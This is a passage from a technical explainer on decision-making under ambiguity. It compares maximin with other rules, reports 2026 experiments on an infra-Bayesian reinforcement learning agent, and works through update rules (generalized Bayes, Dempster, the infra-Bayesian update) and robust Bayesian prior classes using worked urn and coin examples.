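Weak order is also open to dispute. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available expectation is smallest. Between the bet on the event and the sure 0.4, it picks the bet, which falls short by at most 0.1, while the sure 0.4 can fall short by 0.3. If the bet against the event is also available, each bet can fall short by 0.4, while the sure 0.4 still falls short by at most 0.3, so the rule picks the sure 0.4. Adding an option that you don't take has reversed your choice between the other two, which cannot happen if a weak order determines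 your choices. Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which depends on context and can legitimately violate consistency conditions of this kind. He sees aversion to ambiguity as only a "semi-rational" response that emerges when consistency is forced on the agent.

### Why infra-Bayesian agents use maximin

Infra-Bayesian work uses maximin mainly because it gives guarantees. If the true distribution is in the credal set, the agent's expected reward is at least the lower expectation of its choice, and maximin maximizes this bound. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst environment in the set "Murphy", and point out that an agent without a real adversary will do better than the bound. E-admissibility gives no comparable bound. It permits either bet in the running problem, even though the chosen bet's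 expected payoff may be 0.3 and a sure 0.4 is available.

The usefulness of these guarantees depends on what researchers can prove about agents that learn. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a 2023 review, described the general guarantees as still "pretty weak" but the approach as promising.

Learnability is another reason to use maximin. A class of hypotheses is learnable under a decision rule if an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis holds can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable score under each of them, as it gives more weight to the distant future. Some natural classes are learnable under maximin but not, in general, if the agent maximises the sum of the lower expectations of two different reward functions. This argument is unusual because the classical axioms for decision rules don't mention learning. It doesn't single out maximin,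 since Hurwicz's rule and maximax pass the same test. Whether any substantially different rule passes is an open problem.

Infra-Bayesian researchers also claim that other rules reduce to maximin. For Hurwicz's rule the reduction has three steps:

1. Find an option *a* that is best by Hurwicz's rule for the credal set *K*.
2. Find the distribution *q* in *K* under which *a* has its highest expectation.
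3. Replace *K* by the set of averages α*p* + (1 − α)*q*, with *p* ranging over *K*.

Under the new set, the lower expectation of *a* equals its old Hurwicz value. Every other option's lower expectation is at most its own old Hurwicz value, because *q* need not be the best distribution for that option. So *a* is a maximin choice for the new set. With α = 0.5 in the running problem, Hurwicz's rule values each bet at 0.5. If *a* is the bet on the event, *q* is 0.7, the new set is [0.5, 0.7], and maximin takes the bet on the event.

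The algebra is correct, but the new set doesn't describe the evidence. If we had broken the tie in favour of the bet against the event, the set would have been [0.3, 0.5]. You have to solve the problem by Hurwicz's rule before you know which set to use, and the set changes with the payoffs. Minimax regret also reduces to maximin, with a similar drawback. If you subtract the best expectation available under each distribution from an action's expectation under that distribution, the action with the highest minimum difference has the smallest worst-case regret. These differences have the measure-plus-constant form of an infradistribution (after a shift to make the constants non-negative), but the constants depend on the agent's options and rewards. Both reductions show that maximin is a flexible mathematical form, but not that an agent should apply it to the credal set its evidence supports.

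### Is maximin too pessimistic?

The worst case may have little to do with what is likely. Suppose a meteor might hit tomorrow. Ordinary work today is worth 1 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and saying goodbye to your family is worth 0.2 either way. If your credal set puts no upper limit on the probability of a hit, the lowest expected value of work is 0, so saying goodbye is the maximin choice.

The usual reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and applies the worst case only within each one. Under a hypothesis that limits the chance of a hit to one in a million, work is worth almost 1. In the running problem, if the agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that *p* is in [0.3, 0.7] and 1/2 to the hypothesis that it is in [0.6, 0.7], the guarantee for the bet on the event is the average of 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.45, and the agent takes the bet. A hypothesis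 under which every action is equally bad adds the same amount to every action's value, so it doesn't affect the choice.

This reply answers the crude version of the objection, in which the agent fears every conceivable disaster. But it moves the difficulty to the choice of hypotheses and prior, which infra-Bayesianism was supposed to make less delicate. Within a hypothesis, pessimism can also stop the agent from using evidence at all. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove that ignoring all the data is maximin-optimal in a large class of policy choices where even unlimited data would leave a policy's effect partly unknown.

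For example, suppose a treatment's effect may be anything from −1 to 1, no treatment is worth 0, and the noise in the data is Gaussian, so any result is possible whatever the effect. A rule that treats patients after some set of favourable results would sometimes treat them even if the effect were negative, so its worst-case expectation is below zero. Never treating guarantees zero, so maximin never treats, however good the results look. Minimax regret does use the data in such cases, because it also counts failing to give a helpful treatment as a loss. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the effect is uncertain enough, every minimax-regret rule sometimes randomises its recommendation.

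If an agent with a credal set can stake any amount *x* on a gamble *g*, it should also stake either the maximum or nothing, because the stake changes its lower expectation by *x* times the lower expectation of *g*. With a general infradistribution, the best stake can be in between. In the earlier two-point example, the value of a gamble is min{0.9*f*(0) + 0.1*f*(1), 0.5*f*(1) + 0.5}. Suppose you have 0.5 to stake at even odds on outcome 0. Staking *x* gives the smaller of 0.5 + 0.8*x* and 0.75 − 0.5*x*, which is highest when *x* is about 0.19. Infradistributions can therefore represent milder caution than credal sets allow, but we still need to specify what evidence would justify those weights and constants.

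### The 2026 experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and compared it with Bayesian agents. As a check, they gave their agent a single a-measure, so there was no set over which to take a worst case, and it behaved exactly like the Bayesian agent.

In an interval bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that pay 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays with a probability in [0.3, 0.7] and arm 2 with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. These probabilities can change at every step, perhaps under an adversary's control. The maximin agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull. Randomising can't raise this guarantee, because both arms can be at their lowest probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4, at the same time. Arm 2 falls short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, while arm 1 can fall short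 by 0.5.

Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed region. Arm 1 is the better choice at only one of the four corners, where the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the region would choose arm 2, as the maximin agent does. So the experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the intervals don't supply, but it doesn't show that maximin beats a sensible prior. The maximin agent also never switches, even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making arm 1 look attractive, but that is a good reason only if there might be an adversary.

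The trap bandit allows some learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more, but assigns no probability to the world being risky. It learns by an update rule that the next section explains. The Bayesian agents do assign a probability to a risky world. Median regret over a run, for agents that always take the action they currently rate best, was as follows:

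| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior (99%) | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior (1%) | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior (1%) | 0.4 | 0.015 |

Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

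The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Such a pull has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other arm. Avoiding the better arm in a safe world lowers the expected payoff by only 0.4 per pull. So the infra-Bayesian agent's median run contained one trapped pull in the mostly risky setting and 99 needlessly cautious pulls in the mostly safe one.

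A median doesn't reflect rare disasters, so it could understate the Bayesian's regret in the mostly safe setting. But even if the Bayesian pulled the trapped arm 100 times in every risky world, this would add only 1% of 960, or 9.6, to its average regret, which is still well below the regret from constant caution.

Once the agent knows which arm gives more reward, avoiding that arm is worthwhile if the probability of a risky world exceeds 0.4/(0.4 + 9.6), or 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids it at any probability, because its beliefs about the type of world are vacuous. This protects it from a badly wrong prior when risky worlds are common, but it loses almost all the available gain when they are rare. An agent using the same maximin rule with a credal set that capped the probability at 1% would value the better arm at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and pull it. Much of the infra-Bayesian agent's caution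 therefore comes from how little it was told, and only part from maximin.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1, and an opaque box holds 10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy α was above 0.55, where the expected payoff of doing so, 10α, exceeds that of taking both boxes, 10(1 − α) + 1. It succeeds because it evaluates whole policies and its model lets the prediction depend on the policy. Pessimism doesn't affect this result, because the agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy exactly.

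## Updating a credal set on evidence

An agent that learns must revise its credal set after each observation. The standard method is to condition every distribution in the set on the observation. A maximin agent that does this can abandon its earlier plans. Infra-Bayesianism uses a different rule that lets the agent keep its plans, but the updated beliefs then depend on payoffs in situations that did not occur.

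### The generalized Bayes rule

The *generalized Bayes rule* conditions every distribution in a credal set *K* on the observed event *B* and keeps the resulting set. If every distribution gives *B* a positive probability, the new lower expectation is

$$\underline{E}(f\mid B)=\min_{p\in K}\frac{E_p(f\,1_B)}{p(B)},$$

where $1_B$ is 1 on *B* and 0 elsewhere. Take the triangle with vertices (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), and suppose you learn that *c* is false. Conditioning the vertices gives *a* probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, so the probability of *a* now lies between 0.2 and 0.7. It is enough to check the vertices because conditioning maps line segments to line segments.

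The rule gives the same conditional prices as the betting theory. The price of *f* given *B* is the μ at which the refundable deal $1_B(f-\mu)$ has a lower expectation of zero. For a bet on *a* at a price of 0.2, the deal pays 0.8 on *a*, −0.2 on *b* and nothing on *c*. Its expectations at the three vertices are 0.1, 0.5 and 0, so its lower expectation is 0.

Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derives the same rule from preferences. Under its main axiom, an agent who would be indifferent between *f* and a sure amount μ given *B* must, before learning anything, be indifferent between μ and a gamble that pays *f* if *B* happens and μ if it doesn't. Pires grants that the rule can look extreme, since it keeps distributions under which the evidence was very unlikely, but argues that a cautious agent shouldn't reject a distribution without being sure it is wrong.

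If the credal set is the core of a 2-monotone capacity *v*, the updated lower probability of an event *A* inside *B* can be computed directly from *v* as *v*(*A*) / [*v*(*A*) + 1 − *v*(*A* ∪ *B<sup>c</sup>*)]. For *a* in the triangle, this is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. But *Neo-additive capacities and updating* (Eichberger, Grant and Lefort, 2009) shows that the core of the updated capacity can be larger than the set of updated distributions. The two sets are always equal only for a small family of capacities, which includes the one whose core is the triangle. For other capacities, an agent that stores only the lower probabilities of events may lose information when it updates.

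### Dilation

Someone tosses a fair coin, and a boxer fights a wrestler. You know that the fight is independent of the coin, but you know nothing about the boxer's probability *x* of winning. A friend who has seen both results tells you only whether they match. They match if the coin lands heads and the boxer wins, or if it lands tails and the boxer loses.

The probability of a match is *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1/2, whatever *x* is. Given a match, the probability of heads is (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x*. Given a mismatch, it is 1 − *x*. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, learning either one widens your probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1]. This widening, which happens whatever you learn, is called *dilation*. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, uses a version that also leaves open whether the fight depends on the coin, and the probability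 of heads dilates in the same way.

This effect is less odd than it seems because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the news is irrelevant to the coin only if *x* = 1/2. Someone who was sure the boxer would win could infer the coin's result from the news. In every distribution in the set, the prior probability of heads is also the average of the two possible posteriors, *x* and 1 − *x*. The two posterior sets differ, even though both give heads the interval [0, 1]. After a match, heads and a win for the boxer have the same probability, while after a mismatch their probabilities sum to one.

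Dilation follows from a correct calculation, but it can leave a maximin agent worse off. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays 1 on heads and a sure 0.4. Before your friend speaks, the bet is worth 0.5. After either answer, its lower expectation is 0, so you take the 0.4. If you foresee this, you should be willing to pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer. A Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid information, because free information cannot lower a Bayesian's expected payoff.

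Martin proves that the generalized Bayes rule can't cause the opposite problem, where an interval narrows whatever you learn. Each prior probability is an average of posterior ones, so at least one possible observation leaves the upper probability at least as high as before, and at least one leaves the lower probability at least as low.

### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of red is 1/3, the probability *q* of black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − *q*. Someone draws a ball and tells you whether it is yellow. If it isn't, you bet on red or on black, and a correct bet pays 1. There are two versions of the game. In one, you get nothing if the ball is yellow, and in the other you get 1. The lower expectations of the possible plans are:

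| Plan if the ball is not yellow | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 2/3 |

When yellow pays, betting on black wins on 60 balls for certain, so maximin plans to bet on black.

Now suppose you learn that the ball is not yellow. Conditioning each distribution gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + *q*), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so you now bet on red. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, a conflict between the plan made in advance and the choice made after the evidence. Switching lowers your guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3, because all 60 non-red balls might be black.

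The conflict also arises with a less extreme set. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives an example of the reversal with 40 black balls out of 120, where the probabilities of red and yellow range only from 1/4 to 5/12. Hanany and Klibanoff also point out that the reversal doesn't depend on the details of the update rule. Once you know the ball is not yellow, the remaining choices and payoffs are the same in both versions of the game. Any rule that considers only what is still possible must therefore recommend the same bet in both, even though the best plans for the two versions differ.

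Changing which distributions the agent keeps doesn't avoid this problem. *Maximum-likelihood updating* keeps only the distributions that gave the evidence its highest probability. Cheng (2019) proposed a compromise that shrinks the credal set towards those distributions before conditioning. In the urn example, "not yellow" is most probable when *q* = 2/3, so shrinking the set halfway leaves *q* between 1/3 and 2/3. After conditioning, black is worth 1/2 and red 1/3. The agent therefore prefers black, which follows its original plan if yellow pays 1 but not if yellow pays 0.

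### The infra-Bayesian update

Let *g* be the payoff your plan earns in the outcomes where *B* does not happen. In the urn game, this is what you would have received for a yellow ball. Start from an a-measure (*m*, *b*), with *m* the weights and *b* the constant. Before the evidence arrives, it values the plan of receiving *f* on *B* and *g* elsewhere at

$$m(f\,1_B)+m(g\,1_{B^c})+b.$$

Only the first term depends on what you do after learning *B*. This suggests the following update for a set of a-measures:

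1. Cut each measure down to *B*, by removing its weight on every other outcome.
2. Add the payoff expected elsewhere, $m(g\,1_{B^c})$, to its constant.
3. Renormalise the whole set, so that a certain 0 on *B* has value 0 and a certain 1 has value 1.

If *h* is the functional that gives the value of each gamble, and (*f*, *g*) stands for the gamble that pays *f* on *B* and *g* elsewhere, the new functional is

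$$h'(f)=\frac{h(f,g)-h(0,g)}{h(1,g)-h(0,g)}.$$

The denominator and the subtracted term don't depend on *f*, so the agent ranks its options after learning *B* as it ranked the corresponding plans beforehand. This makes the rule dynamically consistent.

In the urn example, the distribution with probability *q* of black becomes a measure with weight 1/3 on red and *q* on black. If yellow pays 1, the constant attached to this measure is 2/3 − *q*. The set is already normalised, because the smallest constant is 0 and the weights and constant always sum to 1. A bet on black is worth *q* + (2/3 − *q*) = 2/3. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − *q*), which has a minimum of 1/3 at *q* = 2/3. The agent therefore bets on black, as planned.

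If yellow pays 0, the constants are all 0. A guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1/3 + *q*, or 1/3 in the worst case, so renormalising multiplies every weight by 3. A bet on red is then worth 1 and a bet on black is worth 0. The agent bets on red, as it had planned in this version of the game.

With a single distribution, the term $m(g\,1_{B^c})$ is the same in *h*(*f*, *g*) and *h*(0, *g*), so it cancels. The result is $E_p(f\,1_B)/p(B)$, which is Bayes' rule and does not depend on *g*. With several distributions, the term may not cancel, because the worst distribution for (*f*, *g*) may differ from the worst for (0, *g*).

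Aryal and colleagues use this rule in their software agent, where *g* is the return the agent's policy would have earned in the histories now ruled out. The steps before renormalisation are linear, so updating never adds to the extreme points the agent has to store.

An agent with a prior over several hypotheses updates each one separately. Kosoy and Appel prove that each hypothesis's weight is then multiplied by its own value of *h*(1, *g*) − *h*(0, *g*), which replaces the probability of the evidence in Bayes' rule. This is how the agent in the trap bandit learned which arm paid more. For example, suppose you give equal weight to the urn with unknown proportions and to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour. After "not yellow" with *g* = 1, the multipliers are 1 and 2/3, so the urn with unknown proportions now has weight 0.6. With *g* = 0, the multipliers are 1/3 and 2/3 and its weight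 is 1/3, so which hypothesis the observation supports depends on what yellow would have paid.

### Dempster's rule and division by the lower probability

For a credal set and *g* = 1, the formula simplifies. The subtracted term is $1-\overline{P}(B)$, the denominator is $\overline{P}(B)$, and a bet on an event *A* inside *B* is worth

$$h'(1_A)=1-\frac{\overline{P}(B\setminus A)}{\overline{P}(B)}.$$

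This is *Dempster's rule* of conditioning, which Smets and Shafer use for belief functions. It divides the upper probability that the event and the evidence both occur by the upper probability of the evidence. When *g* = 0, a gamble *f* is worth $\underline{E}(f\,1_B)/\underline{P}(B)$, which divides by the lower probability of the evidence instead. The two rules differ only in the payoff they assume if *B* does not occur, although they look like rival theories of evidence.

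The generalized Bayes rule also fits this pattern. By Pires's axiom, it assumes that each bet pays its own conditional value if *B* doesn't happen, so it uses a different *g* for each bet. For "not yellow", the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Payoff assumed on yellow | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | The bet's own value | 1/3 | 0 |
| Division by lower probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
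| Infra-Bayesian with *g* = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Dempster's rule and maximum-likelihood updating agree on the urn. Hanany and Klibanoff cite a proof that they do so whenever the credal set is the core of a 2-monotone capacity. They can differ for other sets. Suppose the set is the segment from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 0.9, 0.1), and you learn that the third outcome did not occur. The first distribution assigns this evidence probability 1, so maximum likelihood keeps only that distribution and values a bet on the first outcome at 0.5. Dempster's rule values the same bet at 1 − 0.9/1 = 0.1.

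Using Dempster's rule for every decision can lead to a sure loss. Suppose three prisoners, A, B and C, are equally likely to receive the only pardon. The guard, who knows the result, names either B or C as someone who won't be pardoned. If A is pardoned, the guard can name either, with unknown probabilities. Whichever name you hear, Dempster's rule raises the probability that A is pardoned from 1/3 to 1/2. You would sell a bet that pays 1 if A is pardoned for 0.34 before the guard answers and buy it back for 0.49 afterwards, losing 0.15 whatever happens. The generalized Bayes rule gives A a probability interval from 0 to 1/2, which is another case of dilation but doesn't commit you to buying the bet back.

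An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this loss as long as *g* is what its plan would have earned. The value *g* = 1 is correct for the urn when yellow pays 1, but wrong for someone trading bets without that payoff. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, argue more generally that choosing among update rules requires judgement, because the rules often lead to incompatible inferences. Specifying *g* makes part of that judgement explicit, since *g* depends on the decision problem and can't be determined from the evidence alone.

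### Why the result need not be a credal set

Suppose a yellow ball pays 1/2. After "not yellow", the measures have weight 1/3 on red and *q* on black, with constants of (2/3 − *q*)/2. A certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 1 is worth 2/3. Dividing by 2/3 and keeping the two extreme cases gives

$$h'(f)=\min\Big\{\tfrac12 f(\text{red})+\tfrac12,\ \ \tfrac12 f(\text{red})+f(\text{black})\Big\}.$$

The first expression comes from the urn with no black balls and the second from the urn with no yellow ones.

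A bet that pays 1 on black and a bet that pays 1/2 on black are both worth 1/2 here. No credal set produces this ranking, because a credal set gives the two bets equal value only when the lower probability of black is 0, which would make both bets worth 0.

This already holds before the draw. A bet that pays 1/2 on both black and yellow guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3, since 60 of the 90 balls win. Raising the payoff on black to 1 leaves the guarantee at 1/3, because there may be no black balls. Removing the payoff on black lowers the guarantee to 0, because there may be no yellow balls. An agent that keeps this ranking after learning "not yellow" has to remember what yellow would have paid, which the constants store.

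Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule that always produces a credal set can preserve a maximin agent's ranking of all the available plans that agree outside the observed event. Such a rule can at most keep the chosen plan optimal. The infra-Bayesian update preserves the full ranking because it allows posteriors that are not credal sets.

### Where the rule came from

Gilboa and Schmeidler published the basic rule in 1993. As Pires describes it, you choose a fixed payoff for the outcomes outside *B*, and you prefer one act to another given *B* if you preferred it beforehand when both acts gave that payoff outside *B*. Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured the best available prize as the fixed payoff, which leads to maximum likelihood and so to Dempster's rule for beliefs that a 2-monotone capacity can represent. They considered this choice suitably pessimistic because it treats learning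 *B* as a disappointment. Dynamic consistency instead requires filling in the payoff of the plan actually chosen, a rule that Hanany and Klibanoff attribute to Machina and Schmeidler (1992).

Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with the infra-Bayesian update and considers the combination with reinforcement learning the more important novelty. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 version describes beliefs only as preferences between acts, while the 2020 infra-Bayesian version represents the updated beliefs as a set of a-measures, which the agent can store and update again. If *g* stays the same, updating on one event and then another gives the same result as updating once on both.

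The 2020 version also covers evidence that doesn't rule outcomes in or out completely. If *L*(ω) is the probability that outcome ω would produce your observation, you replace (*f*, *g*) in the formula with *Lf* + (1 − *L*)*g*. Kosoy has since doubted that infra-Bayesianism needed a good update rule, and considers finding good learning algorithms more important.

### Should payoffs that did not occur matter?

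One objection is that what a yellow ball would have paid is irrelevant once you know the ball isn't yellow. This objection relies on a principle economists call *consequentialism*, which requires preferences after an event to depend only on what can still happen. Bayesian agents satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but the urn example shows that an agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot satisfy both. Eichberger and colleagues conclude that one of the two must be given up, and they keep consequentialism.

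Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, use the dilemma against the whole approach. They argue that accepting Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information. Both occur in the examples above, where the maximin agent that conditions every distribution would pay not to learn whether the coin matches the fight, and the infra-Bayesian agent lets a payoff it can no longer receive influence its bet. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour results from basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Even with this explanation, someone who finds both kinds of behaviour unacceptable can take them as a reason to use a single distribution.

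Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) keep both principles by restricting the credal set. Conditioning every distribution is dynamically consistent if the set is "rectangular" with respect to a fixed sequence of observations (a later section explains this condition). For the urn, this requires adding distributions until the probability of red can be as low as 1/9, so the set no longer reflects your knowledge that a third of the balls are red. Under maximin, you then plan to bet on red in both versions of the game, which removes the inconsistency but no longer matches Ellsberg's choices.

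Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism but keep credal sets. Their rules condition only some of the distributions, selected according to the plan and the available options. In the urn game where yellow pays, the least restrictive of these rules keeps the distributions under which black is at least as likely as red. Black is then worth 1/2 and red 1/3, so the agent keeps its plan. When yellow pays nothing, the rule keeps the distributions under which red is at least as likely as black. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that some dependence on the available options is unavoidable if the posterior has to be a credal set. The infra-Bayesian formula needs only *g*, although the agent must still consider its options to choose the plan that determines *g*.

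The argument for letting *g* matter is that doing so protects the guarantee that justified maximin. Suppose you play the urn game many times with the same urn, replacing the ball each time, and yellow always pays 1. Betting on black wins at least two thirds of the rounds in the long run, whatever the urn contains. Switching to red after learning "not yellow" wins every round if the urn has no black balls, but only a third of them if it has no yellow ones, so its guarantee is lower. An agent that wants guarantees for its whole policy therefore has a good reason to keep betting on black. The argument is weaker for someone who has just arrived, knows the ball isn't yellow, and never had a stake in yellow.

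The infra-Bayesian posterior is also harder to interpret. In the example of the coin and the boxer, suppose you plan to take the bet on heads rather than the sure 0.4, whatever your friend says. After a match, the infra-Bayesian update gives the bet a normalised value of 1 and the sure payment 0.4, so you keep the bet and have no reason to avoid the information. The bet's value is 1 because its payoffs after a match and after a mismatch hedge each other, not because heads is certain. If you reused this posterior for a new bet on the same toss, with nothing at stake had the results not matched, you would pay almost 1 for a bet whose lower expectation is 0. Likewise, to say how likely the drawn ball is to be black, you need the interval from 0 to 2/3 that the generalized Bayes rule gives, since the infra-Bayesian value changes with what yellow would have paid.

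## Drawing inferences from a set of priors

Someone learning about an unknown quantity from data often has no good reason to choose one prior over similar ones. In *robust Bayesian analysis*, you choose a whole class of priors, compute the range of posteriors they produce, and judge whether that range is narrow enough to act on.

Suppose the prior probability of a hypothesis is between 0.4 and 0.6, and you observe evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor of 4, called the *likelihood ratio*. A prior of 0.4 has odds of 2 to 3, which become 8 to 3, a probability of about 0.73. A prior of 0.6 has odds of 3 to 2, which become 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. The posterior interval is therefore about [0.73, 0.86]. If you would act on the hypothesis at any probability above 0.7, every prior in the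 set leads to the same decision. If your threshold is 0.8, the decision depends on the prior, and you need more evidence or a narrower set of priors to settle it.

Evidence can also lengthen the interval. The same likelihood ratio turns [0.1, 0.3] into [0.31, 0.63]. The ratio between the odds at the two ends stays constant (2.25 in the first example, before and after), because the evidence multiplies both odds by the same number. The interval gets short only when the evidence pushes it close to 0 or 1.

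### Contamination classes

The *ε-contamination class* starts from a base prior *P*\* and lets a fraction ε of the probability go anywhere:

$$\{(1-\varepsilon)P^*+\varepsilon Q:\ Q\text{ any distribution}\}.$$

A base prior of 1/2 with ε = 0.2 gives the interval [0.4, 0.6]. The triangle of distributions over *a*, *b* and *c* is also a contamination class, with base (0.4, 0.6, 0) and ε = 0.5. The statistician Peter Huber studied the range of posterior probabilities over such classes in 1973, and Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, took the problem up again. Let *L*(θ) be the likelihood, meaning the probability of the data if the unknown quantity is θ. The lower posterior probability of a set *A* of values is

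$$\underline{P}(A\mid\text{data})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\int_A L\,dP^*}{(1-\varepsilon)\int L\,dP^*+\varepsilon\,\sup_{\theta\notin A}L(\theta)}.$$

The posterior probability of *A* is lowest when the contamination puts all its probability on the value outside *A* that fits the data best, and highest when all of it is on the best-fitting value inside *A*. With two hypotheses and likelihoods of 4 and 1, the formula gives a lower probability of 1.6/(2 + 0.2) = 0.73, as before.

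Suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of heads, with a uniform base prior on θ and ε = 0.2. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the base prior alone gives a probability of 0.89 that the coin favours heads. Over the whole class, this probability ranges from 0.67 to 0.93.

Inferences are weaker for more precise questions. Suppose 70% of the tosses keep landing heads, and you compute the usual 95% interval for θ from the base prior. The lower probability that θ is in that interval is about 0.47 after 1,000 tosses and 0.09 after 100,000. As the interval shrinks, the base prior has less and less probability near the best-fitting values, while the contamination can still put a lump of probability 0.2 just outside the interval. Sivaganesan and Berger computed ranges for contaminations that must have a single peak. Requiring that peak to be in the same place as the base prior's also rules out the lump.

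Walley used this wide class in 2002. According to Martin, if ε is at least 2/3, tests based on the set of posteriors keep their error rates at or below any chosen level up to 0.5, whatever the true value of θ. However, the resulting intervals shrink more slowly than standard ones, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

A class of priors can also look informative and still not constrain the posterior at all. Suppose you know only that the prior mean of θ is exactly 1/2. One such prior has probability 0.4901 on θ = 0, 0.4999 on θ = 1 and 0.01 on θ = 0.01. Seven heads and three tails are impossible at θ = 0 and θ = 1, so the posterior puts probability 1 on θ = 0.01, although most tosses landed heads. Similar priors can put all the posterior probability on any other value strictly between 0 and 1. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) traces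 such failures to priors in the class that give the observed data an arbitrarily small probability. In a contamination class with ε below 1, the base prior prevents this as long as it gives the data a positive probability.

### A sensitivity check or a belief

Robust Bayesians usually treat the class of priors as a sensitivity check. On this view, there is one prior you would state if you had enough time and skill, and the class contains the candidates for it. Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi describe the global version as considering every prior that fits the information the expert has given. Robust Bayesians take a wide posterior range as a sign that the prior needs more thought.

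Martin says that robust Bayesians want to use a single posterior in the end. Berger and Berliner study one way to get it, by selecting the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable. In the coin example, this prior puts the whole contamination on θ = 0.7, the observed frequency, and gives a probability of 0.93 that the coin favours heads, which is the top of the range. Selecting a prior this way can therefore lose the caution that the class was supposed to provide.

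For Walley, the set itself is the belief. Miranda separates two sources of imprecision. *Incompleteness* means you can't state your probabilities exactly, perhaps because you lack the time or computing power. *Indeterminacy* means you neither prefer one of two bets nor regard them as equivalent, perhaps because your information is limited or conflicting. The sensitivity reading accounts only for incompleteness. If your opinion is indeterminate, no prior in the set is the correct one, and a wide posterior may be the right conclusion.

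Both readings use the generalized Bayes rule, but they lead to different next steps. If you need a probability of 0.8 and have the interval [0.73, 0.86], the next step under the first reading is to refine the prior, while under the second you can leave the question open or apply a rule such as maximin to the whole interval.

### Near-ignorance and the imprecise Dirichlet model

If a belief is a set of priors, someone who knows almost nothing should have a very large set. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) follow Walley in requiring a model of ignorance to satisfy two principles. *Symmetry* means that you shouldn't favour one possible outcome over another. *Embedding* means that the probability of an event shouldn't depend on how you divide up the alternatives.

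No single prior satisfies both principles. Bradley illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. If you divide the possible side lengths into two equal ranges, symmetry gives probability 1/2 to a side of at most 1 metre. If you divide the possible face areas into four equal ranges, symmetry gives probability 1/4 to a face of at most 1 square metre, even though these are the same cubes. Walley proved that only the vacuous model satisfies both principles, and that a vacuous prior always produces a vacuous posterior.

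A *near-ignorant* set of priors is his compromise. It is a set of priors over the chances of the outcomes, and it is vacuous about some functions of those chances but not about all of them. The best-known example is Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model*. For a coin, a Dirichlet prior works like a record of *s* imaginary earlier tosses, a fraction *t* of which landed heads. After *k* heads in *n* real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (*k* + *st*)/(*n* + *s*). The model fixes *s* and allows every *t* between 0 and 1, which gives the bounds

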